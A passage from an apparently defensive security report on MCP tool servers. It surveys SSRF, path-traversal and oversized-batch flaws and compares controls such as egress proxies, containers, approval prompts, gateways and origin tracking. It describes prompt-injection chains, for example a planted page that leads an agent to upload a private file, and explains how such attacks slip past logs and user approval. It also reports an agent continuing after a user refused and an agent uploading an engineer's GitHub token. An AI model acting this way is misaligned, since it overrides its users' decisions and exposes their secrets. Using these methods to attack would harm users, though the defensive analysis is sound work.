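| Scanner | How it decides | Servers flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Model reviews each tool | 119 | 44% |
| ToFu | Hostile values, then manual review | 118 | 43% |
| CodeQL | Patterns in source code | 95 | 35% |
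| ToolFuzz | Failures when an agent uses the tool | 92 | 34% |
| VIPER-MCP, first stage | Argument can reach a dangerous function | 48 | 18% |
| Cisco's scanner | Mainly tool descriptions and code behaviour | 46 | 17% |
| VIPER-MCP, second stage | Agent carries out the attack | 11 | 4% |

The scanners also flagged different servers. Of the 273 servers, 206 (75%) were flagged by at least one scanner, so combining the results of several scanners would produce a figure close to Endor Labs' 82%.

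CodeQL raised 59 alerts on a Google Workspace server, but the main ones concerned issues unrelated to tool arguments, such as sensitive names in logs. VIPER-MCP's agent ran a command through a tool that executes AppleScript, Apple's scripting language, and counted this as an exploit. ToFu ran the same tool more than 2,000 times without raising an alert, because the tool is meant to run scripts.

VIPER-MCP's second stage can also miss flaws. On one server, its first stage and ToFu both found SSRF, but the second-stage agent tried only a harmless public address and so did not confirm the flaw. The number of demonstrated exploits therefore depends partly on how persistently the testing program attacks.

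The surveys compare as follows:

| Survey | Sample | What it counted | Path traversal | SSRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endor Labs | 2,614 implementations | Use of a risky function | 82% | No figure |
| Securin | About 2,500 servers | Probably a missing check | Nearly 50% | No figure |
| BlueRock | Over 7,000 exposed servers | Probably a missing check | No figure | 36.7% |
| Zha and colleagues | 10,121 servers | Reports by a program | Not separate | 30 reports per 100 servers |
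| Ananto and colleagues | 273 servers that ran | Reproduced flaws | At most 23% | At most 2.6% |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | Suspicious response to a test | 5.8%, with related flaws | 7.0% |
| Li and Gao | About 31,000 registry entries | Unchecked route to a risky function | 2.7% for all code flaws | Included in the 2.7% |
| Oliveira and Fiser | About 19,000 repositories | Flaws confirmed by hand, scaled up | About 0.6 per 100 | Fewer |
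| VIPER-MCP | 39,884 repositories | Attacks carried out by an agent | 0.27 per 100 for all flaws | Included in the 0.27 |

The figure from Ananto and colleagues is probably the most useful for someone installing a server that handles files, because they reproduced the flaws on running servers. It is far too high for anyone to assume that a server checks its paths.

### Which servers end up in the sample

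Each survey counts every server once, however many people use it, so an abandoned weekend project counts as much as mcp-atlassian, which has millions of downloads. Endor Labs found that individuals built 75% of the MCP servers it studied, many of them without the safeguards a company would have.

Leaving out unpopular servers wouldn't necessarily lower the rates. TrendAI, Trend Micro's AI security brand, later catalogued 4,982 security issues in 2,259 servers and warns companies not to rely on popularity scores. Ananto and colleagues considered only repositories with at least ten GitHub stars and still found flaws in 43% of the servers they could run.

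Their sample was also selective. They began with 13,875 catalogue entries and ended up with 273 servers after removing duplicates, servers in other languages and those that wouldn't install or run. Many of the excluded servers needed an account with an outside service. A server for a company's customer database is therefore less likely to be in the sample than a simple file tool, though a flaw in the database server could do more harm.

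Duplicates can distort a survey that doesn't remove them. MCP's own collection of reference servers appeared 35 times in the catalogue that Ananto and colleagues used, so one flaw in that collection could have been counted 35 times.

The servers also change quickly. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 were gone three days later. Zha and colleagues published in November 2026, but they collected their list of servers between April and July 2025, before many of the fixes described earlier.

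The SSRF rate among servers that fetch URLs must be higher than the rate among all servers, because a server that only does arithmetic can't have SSRF but still lowers the average. Among the repositories that Ananto and colleagues examined, around 60% contained code for network requests, and between 50% and 60% contained code for opening files.

### What the surveys leave out

None of these surveys gives a rate for denial of service. Padilla's program had three modules for it, including one that floods a server with tool calls, but he didn't run them because they could have disrupted services that people were using. Code scanners have the same difficulty as VIPER-MCP, because the flaw is that the developer didn't set a limit.

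ToFu checks for stalled programs and for input that expands, but none of its 253 confirmed flaws is a denial of service. The researchers ran into the problem by accident during the tests, when a server called DesktopCommanderMCP started processes without limit on their own machine.

A partial survey would be fairly easy, since servers publish the schemas of their tools and a researcher could count the list arguments that have no `maxItems`. The count would indicate how many servers to examine but, like the 82%, not how many are vulnerable, because a server may enforce a limit in its code without declaring it.

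Most surveys also test one tool at a time. Zha and colleagues looked for attacks that need several tools and confirmed 19, in nine of the 100 servers they sampled. When they called only the last tool in each sequence, none of the 19 attacks worked. In one attack, the agent opens an attacker's web page in a browser, clicks the button for choosing a file, and passes the upload tool the path of a private file. The browser then sends the file to the attacker. The vendor of a widely used browser server first considered this outside its security scope but fixed the path handling about two weeks later.

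Even this study covers only tools on the same server, so it would miss a combination like Cyata's.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

Much less is known about whether criminals use these flaws. Nearly all the detailed accounts of a prompt-injected agent passing a malicious URL or path to a tool come from researchers who attacked their own test systems, as GitHub's researcher did with Copilot and Cyata did with the Git server.

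Other demonstrations need no agent. Pluto Security's *MCPwnfluence* describes how anyone on the same local network could take over a machine running mcp-atlassian with two web requests. The attack combines the server's SSRF flaw with a second flaw, CVE-2026-27825, that lets the caller write a downloaded attachment anywhere on the disk. Padilla also called the 414 servers he studied directly, and 380 of them did not use OAuth. An attacker who finds such a server has little reason to plant text and wait for an agent to read it.

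The cloud credential thefts that Arghire reported were real attacks, but they targeted MLflow, not an MCP server. The injection attempts that Microsoft found in public GitHub repositories are closer to the attacks this report covers, but they don't show that any agent followed the injected instructions.

Some well-known incidents did involve agents. *MCP Security Through the Lens of CVE Data and Breach Analysis* lists cases at GitHub, WhatsApp, Supabase and Atlassian and argues that ordinary code flaws didn't cause them. The tools worked as designed, but the model used them on an attacker's behalf. Some of these cases may not have been breaches, since Li and Gao cite the WhatsApp one as research.

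None of the surveys, advisories and incident reports cited here documents a criminal using planted text to make an agent send a victim's tool server an internal URL, a path outside the allowed directory or an oversized batch request.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps the main official record of exploited flaws, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists only flaws with a CVE number and reliable evidence of real attacks. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-5276* (2025) marks the SSRF flaw in the Markdown server as absent from the catalogue. That flaw is an obvious candidate because its description gives a crafted prompt as the method of attack.

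Snyk's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-markdownify-server package, versions* (2025) lists only a proof of concept for the same flaw and gives it a score of 0.03% from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. We can't generalize from one flaw, and the catalogue would miss attacks on flaws without a CVE number, such as the one in Laravel's kit. The prediction system is trained largely on attacks that security companies detect, so a kind of attack that nobody detects will get a low score.

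### Why logs might not reveal an attack

A prompt-injected agent makes an ordinary tool call from the user's host, with the user's login. *MCP security tracks API's playbook* quotes Gianpietro Cutolo of Netskope Threat Labs, who warns that a compromised MCP integration acts "with a user's credentials, and with a plausible audit trail". PointGuard AI, a company that grades MCP servers, points out that such an interaction looks normal in network traffic.

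The server can log the requested URL but not where it came from, because the conversation stays with the host. A local server may leave even less evidence, since its messages never cross the network.

Users may not notice malicious arguments in a tool call. Li and Gao examined four popular hosts and found that three hide a call's arguments by default and show a short summary instead. A model that has followed injected instructions may not warn the user either.

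The damage may also appear in a different system from the one attacked. If an attacker steals cloud credentials through a fetching tool and uses them a day later, the cloud provider's log shows a valid login from an unfamiliar computer. The company may record the incident as stolen credentials without discovering how the attacker got them. An oversized batch request looks like heavy use or a crash, and the operator will probably just restart the server.

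To work out what happened, an investigator would have to match the call the server received with the host's conversation, then find the page or message the model read just before the call. The attacker may have deleted the planted text by then.

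## Controls around the server: network limits, sandboxes, approval and policy checks

When a tool fails to check its arguments properly, the operator can still limit the damage with controls in the network, the operating system and the cloud account. The host's developers can also stop some hostile calls before they reach the server. Each of these controls has gaps, and most do little about at least one of the three risks.

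### Egress control

An egress control is a network rule that limits which addresses a program may contact. Usually, a firewall blocks every outgoing connection from the tool server except those to a proxy, and the proxy decides which destinations to allow. Model Context Protocol gives Smokescreen, an open-source proxy from the payments company Stripe, as an example.

If injected text makes the browser in mcp-webresearch request an internal address, the browser has to send the request through the Smokescreen proxy, which looks up the host name, refuses internal addresses and otherwise makes the connection itself. Because the same program does the lookup and the connection, DNS rebinding doesn't work. The proxy also checks the redirects, images and scripts that the browser loads on its own.

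The firewall rule is essential because some programs ignore proxy settings. Many programs also bypass the proxy for requests to their own machine, so an administrative page there may stay exposed. The proxy needs an allowlist of domains to keep stolen data from reaching an attacker's public site. The allowlist fails if the attacker can receive data through a permitted site, such as a code-sharing service.

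Egress control doesn't prevent path traversal, since reading a local file requires no network request. An allowlist can stop the file server from sending the file out, but the host may pass the contents to another server that can send them. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) warn in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that network isolation gives limited protection when an agent bridges networks by connecting to several MCP servers. Egress control also lets through an oversized batch of public URLs, unless the proxy limits the number of connections.

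### Metadata services that require a token

The older version of Amazon's metadata service answers any plain request. The newer version, IMDSv2, returns a session token only after a PUT request with a special header, and the program must include that token in a header each time it requests data. A tool that only opens pages sends GET requests without these headers, so it gets an error instead of credentials. Google's and Microsoft's metadata services require a fixed header, which also blocks plain GET requests.

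The operator has to turn off Amazon's older version, because a machine that accepts both will still answer a request without a token. A tool that lets the caller choose the method and headers can also complete the token exchange, as Fogel showed with Grafana's server and a simulated service. The token requirement doesn't protect any other internal service, and it has no effect on path traversal or oversized batches.

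### Containers with few folders

A container gives a program its own file system, to which the operator can add selected folders from the machine. This command starts a file server that can read one folder and has no network access:

```bash
docker run -i --rm --read-only --network none \
  --memory 512m --cpus 1 --pids-limit 100 \
  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/data,dst=/srv/data,readonly \
  file-server
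```

If injected text gets past a faulty path check and makes the server open `../../etc/passwd`, the server reads the container's own copy, which doesn't list the machine's real users. A symbolic link can't lead to the user's SSH keys either, because they aren't in the container.

The attacker can still reach everything in the mounted folder and any secret the server holds, such as an API key in its settings. If the folder is writable, the attacker can also use injected text to plant something there that another program later runs outside the container, as in Cyata's attack with a Git filter.

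Docker's `--network none` option prevents SSRF, but a server that fetches URLs needs a network. With Docker's default network settings, that server may be able to reach internal addresses, so it needs egress control. The memory and processor limits keep an oversized batch from taking down the machine, although the server may crash. They don't protect the websites on a long list of URLs from the flood of requests.

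Sandboxing takes effort to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that each new capability needs configuring and that tasks requiring network access break the isolation. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven MCP clients in November 2025 and found no documented sandbox in three of them. It didn't test the sandboxes of the others.

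### Narrow credentials

Restricting the server's credentials limits what an attacker gains from a successful call. If a cloud machine's role can read only one storage bucket, credentials stolen from its metadata service can't open the others. A file server that runs under its own user account can't read files that only other users have permission to read.

Model Context Protocol (MCP) access tokens have scopes, which are named permissions. The MCP documentation recommends starting with a minimal set and requesting more when an operation first needs them. It warns against wildcards such as `files:*`, which make a stolen token much more useful to an attacker.

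Narrow credentials don't stop a prompt-injected agent from misusing a permission the server needs. They also don't limit the number of operations, though a separate API key with a spending limit can cap the bill from an oversized batch.

### Asking the user

Approval can stop a malicious argument only if the user sees it, understands it and is still paying attention. Huang and colleagues rated argument visibility low in Cursor and Langflow, partial in four other clients and high only in Cline. The Cline rating is doubtful, because they write in their introduction that users must scroll sideways to read full values in Cline and Claude Desktop.

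In one test, a malicious tool for adding two numbers had an extra argument called `sidenote`, and the tool's description instructed the model to put the contents of credential files there. Approval windows could leave the end of a long value off screen, which could also hide a stolen token at the end of a long URL.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts are for harmless commands, so this figure alone is weak evidence that users approve dangerous ones. Anthropic therefore commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects,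 so they may have been less careful than usual.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether better prompts help. They divided 80 volunteers among four designs, and each volunteer judged six harmless requests and six that broke the user's restrictions.

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
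|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Even when the prompt showed the exact arguments, as MCP recommends, people approved over two fifths of the unsafe requests. The study was exploratory, and the difference between the last two designs could be due to chance. All of the designs could fail to show that a domain name leads to a private address. A path to the user's SSH keys is easier to recognise, and a prompt could show the number of items in a long list.

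Tired users often grant permanent permission instead, and "Always Allow" usually applies to a tool whatever its arguments. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, give the example of a user whose approval of a price search in a sales folder later lets the agent search the whole home directory. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval.

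Refusing a call may not stop the agent either. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent carried on with a different approach.

### Gateways and automatic checks

A gateway sits between the host and its tool servers and checks each call against rules. It could require that `fetch` use only listed domains, that `read_file` stay below `/srv/data`, and that no list contain more than 20 items. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the gateway now has to inspect every call, because the July 2026 protocol has no sessions for it to approve once at the start.

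Like the host, the gateway has only the text of an argument. A path rule can therefore miss a symbolic link, and an allowlist of domains is safer than a list of forbidden addresses. A limit on list length needs a separate rule for entries that expand, such as network ranges. A network gateway can't inspect calls to a local subprocess.

ConLeash, a program by Li and colleagues, avoids that last problem by running in the MCP client. For each call, it works out which data the tool would read, where the output would go, how sensitive the data is and what the call would change. When approving a call, the user can limit the permission to a particular file, folder or recipient. ConLeash then asks again only when a call falls outside those limits.

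In tests on 984 traces based on real MCP servers, ConLeash automatically permitted 98.3% of harmless calls and caught 99.4% of those that exceeded the user's permission. It added 8.2 milliseconds per step. In 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 calls that exceeded the user's permission (95.5%). These tests assume that the servers are honest.

Claude Code's auto mode uses a language model to decide whether to approve tool calls. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' output, so text planted in a web page doesn't reach it directly. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers.

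In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary calls. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The classifier checks web fetches and calls to outside tools, but not Claude Code's built-in file reads.

### Reading an argument from an HTTP header

The July 2026 option that copies an argument into an HTTP header, so that a gateway needn't parse the message body, takes one addition to the argument's schema:

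```json
"url": { "type": "string", "x-mcp-header": "Url" }
```

The client then has to send this header with the call:

```http
Mcp-Param-Url: https://example.com/news
```

A proxy or firewall can now check the URL against an allowlist with an ordinary header rule, although it still has to decrypt the connection. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to reject the call if the header and the body differ. Otherwise, a caller could put a harmless URL in the header for the gateway and a dangerous one in the body for the server. Older versions of the protocol don't require this comparison, so a gateway that relies on these headers should refuse requests that use those versions.

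The option was designed mainly for routing, such as sending a database query to the right region. It is limited as a security control because server authors don't have to use it and it can't expose a list of URLs. However, a gateway could use it to cap an integer, such as a search depth or a number of threads.

The client encodes a value in Base64 if it contains a non-ASCII character or has a space at either end. A rule that searches for forbidden text would miss such a value unless the gateway decodes it first, while an allowlist would refuse it.

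Network devices can read and log these headers, so authors shouldn't mark arguments that contain secrets. The Model Context Protocol proposal behind the option also warns that a model may have influenced the values. A gateway can refuse a call based on a header, but a harmless-looking header doesn't prove that the caller is entitled to the resource.

### Tracking where a value came from

Gateway rules based only on an argument's value can't distinguish a URL the user typed from one a stranger planted. The host has the conversation, so it can try to tell them apart.

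CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this with two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works. The first model turns the user's request into a program of tool calls without reading any untrusted content. The second model extracts values from web pages and other untrusted text but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, labels each value with its sources, and checks the labels against a policy before each tool call.

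If a planted review contains the address of the metadata service, the second model might extract it as the next page to read. The label would still identify the review as the source, so a policy could stop the fetching tool from using that address.

A policy that rejects every call influenced by untrusted text would also block useful work. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, describe an agent that summarises a web page and emails the summary to the user's boss. The page should influence the body of the email but not the recipient. Their system, PACT, therefore gives each argument a role. Untrusted text may supply "content", such as the text of a message, but may not choose "targets", such as URLs, file paths and recipients.

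PACT can still accept the wrong value from a trusted source. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe an agent that is asked to email the user's manager but takes the legal team's address from the company directory. Their system, IntentFlow, also compares the value with the user's request.

Several of the tests below use AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection against agents that use tools.

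| Design | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | New attack cases in *The Devil is in the Context* | 2.5%, against 17.5% with no defence | 27.5% |
| PromptArmor, a filter for injected text | The same cases | 7.5% | 90% |
| SPA, with origin checks | 949 attack runs on AgentDojo | 0% | 29.0%, against 53.0% without the checks |
| PACT | AgentDojo, three strongest models of five | 0% | 38.1–46.4% |
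| IntentFlow | 200 synthetic attacks | 12.0%, against 50.5% with origin checks alone | 100% of 200 matching harmless tasks |

The first two rows come from *The Devil is in the Context* (2026). CaMeL's developers reported a much smaller loss in 2025, with CaMeL completing 77% of AgentDojo's tasks and an undefended agent completing 84%. The loss evidently depends heavily on the model, the policies and the tasks.

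*SPA* (2026) explains why it can be so high. About 53% of runs with origin checks stopped early, typically because a check blocked untrusted tool output from becoming an argument to a more trusted tool. Agents routinely need to pass output this way, for example when they follow a link from one page to another. The checks also had few attacks to prevent, because SPA plans its calls before reading untrusted content and only four attacks had succeeded without the checks.

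IntentFlow stopped all 134 attacks on arguments that determine where a call goes or what it can reach, and the attacks that succeeded changed only content such as an email's subject. But the benchmark supplied the user's correct intent and marked which documents contained an attack, and a real host would have to work out both. PACT's automatic version identified the right origin for only 77.4% of values on 20 real MCP tools.

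In a separate test, IntentFlow blocked 16 of 30 harmless requests that involved an endpoint, the address a query goes to. A version that asked the user in unclear cases completed 28 of the 30. That result assumes the user always answers correctly, which is optimistic given the studies of approval.

These designs can also cost more to run. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), CaMeL increased an agent's output from 13,120 tokens to 456,105, about 35 times as many, while the input grew by less than two thirds. Some of the increase may come from retries, since the defended agent had up to five attempts at each task. Developers also have to document the format of every tool's results, because CaMeL writes its program before any tool runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes this as a modest, one-time effort.

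None of these tests measured oversized batches. An origin label doesn't show how many items are in a list, and a long list of URLs is part of the task when a user asks an agent to check every page on a site.

### Resisting injection or limiting the call

Researchers and companies disagree about where to put most of the effort. Some try to make the agent resist injected instructions, while others assume an attacker will eventually fool it, so they limit what its calls can do.

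The best evidence that agents can resist prompt injection comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios with hidden instructions ten times each in July 2026. Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Without auto mode or any permission prompts, the average success rate was 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts. A resistant agent also protects users from badly written servers, and it can still follow links that strict origin checks would block.

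Trajectory Labs optimized the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so an attacker who adapted them to the newer models might succeed more often. The same attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and 5.83% of the time with its automatic reviewer. A server's operator usually can't choose which of these models calls it.

*The Devil is in the Context* offers good evidence for limiting calls. None of the selected older attacks worked, even without a defence, but new ones succeeded 17.5% of the time. The exact rate is uncertain because the reported percentages would fit a set of just 40 cases, but a model that resists every known attack may still be vulnerable to a new one. Limits in the network or operating system don't depend on the attack's wording, so a server can't read a file that isn't in its container, whatever the injected text says.

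Limits also help when nobody is attacking. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent misjudged what the user wanted and uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to a company computing cluster, a mistake that resistance to prompt injection wouldn't have prevented.

Limits on calls vary widely in how much they disrupt an agent's work. Origin checks cut SPA's completed tasks by almost half, while requiring a token for the metadata service rarely has any effect. A server's operator should therefore start with network rules, containers and narrow credentials, which work with any model. The host's developers can also improve the agent's resistance to prompt injection, and save strict origin checks for tasks in which a wrong URL or path would do serious harm.

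| Control | SSRF | Path traversal | Oversized batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egress proxy | Blocks internal addresses; an allowlist also restricts public ones | Can stop the server from sending a file out, but not from reading it | Helps only if it limits connections |
| Metadata service that requires a token | Protects cloud credentials from a simple fetch | No effect | No effect |
| Container with few folders | Helps only if its network is off or restricted | Protects files outside the mounted folders | Memory and processor limits protect the rest of the machine |
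| Narrow credentials | Reduce what stolen credentials can do | Limit which files the server can open | A spending limit caps the bill |
| User approval | Weak, since a domain name can hide a private address | Weak, though an unusual path may stand out | Weak unless the prompt shows the number of items |
| Gateway rules | Strong with an allowlist of domains | Catch `..` and absolute paths, but not links | Limit list length, but may miss items that expand |
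| `x-mcp-header` | Lets a gateway check a marked URL | Lets a gateway check a marked path | Works for an integer, but not for a list |
| Origin tracking | Can refuse a URL that untrusted text supplied | Can refuse a path that untrusted text supplied | Untested |
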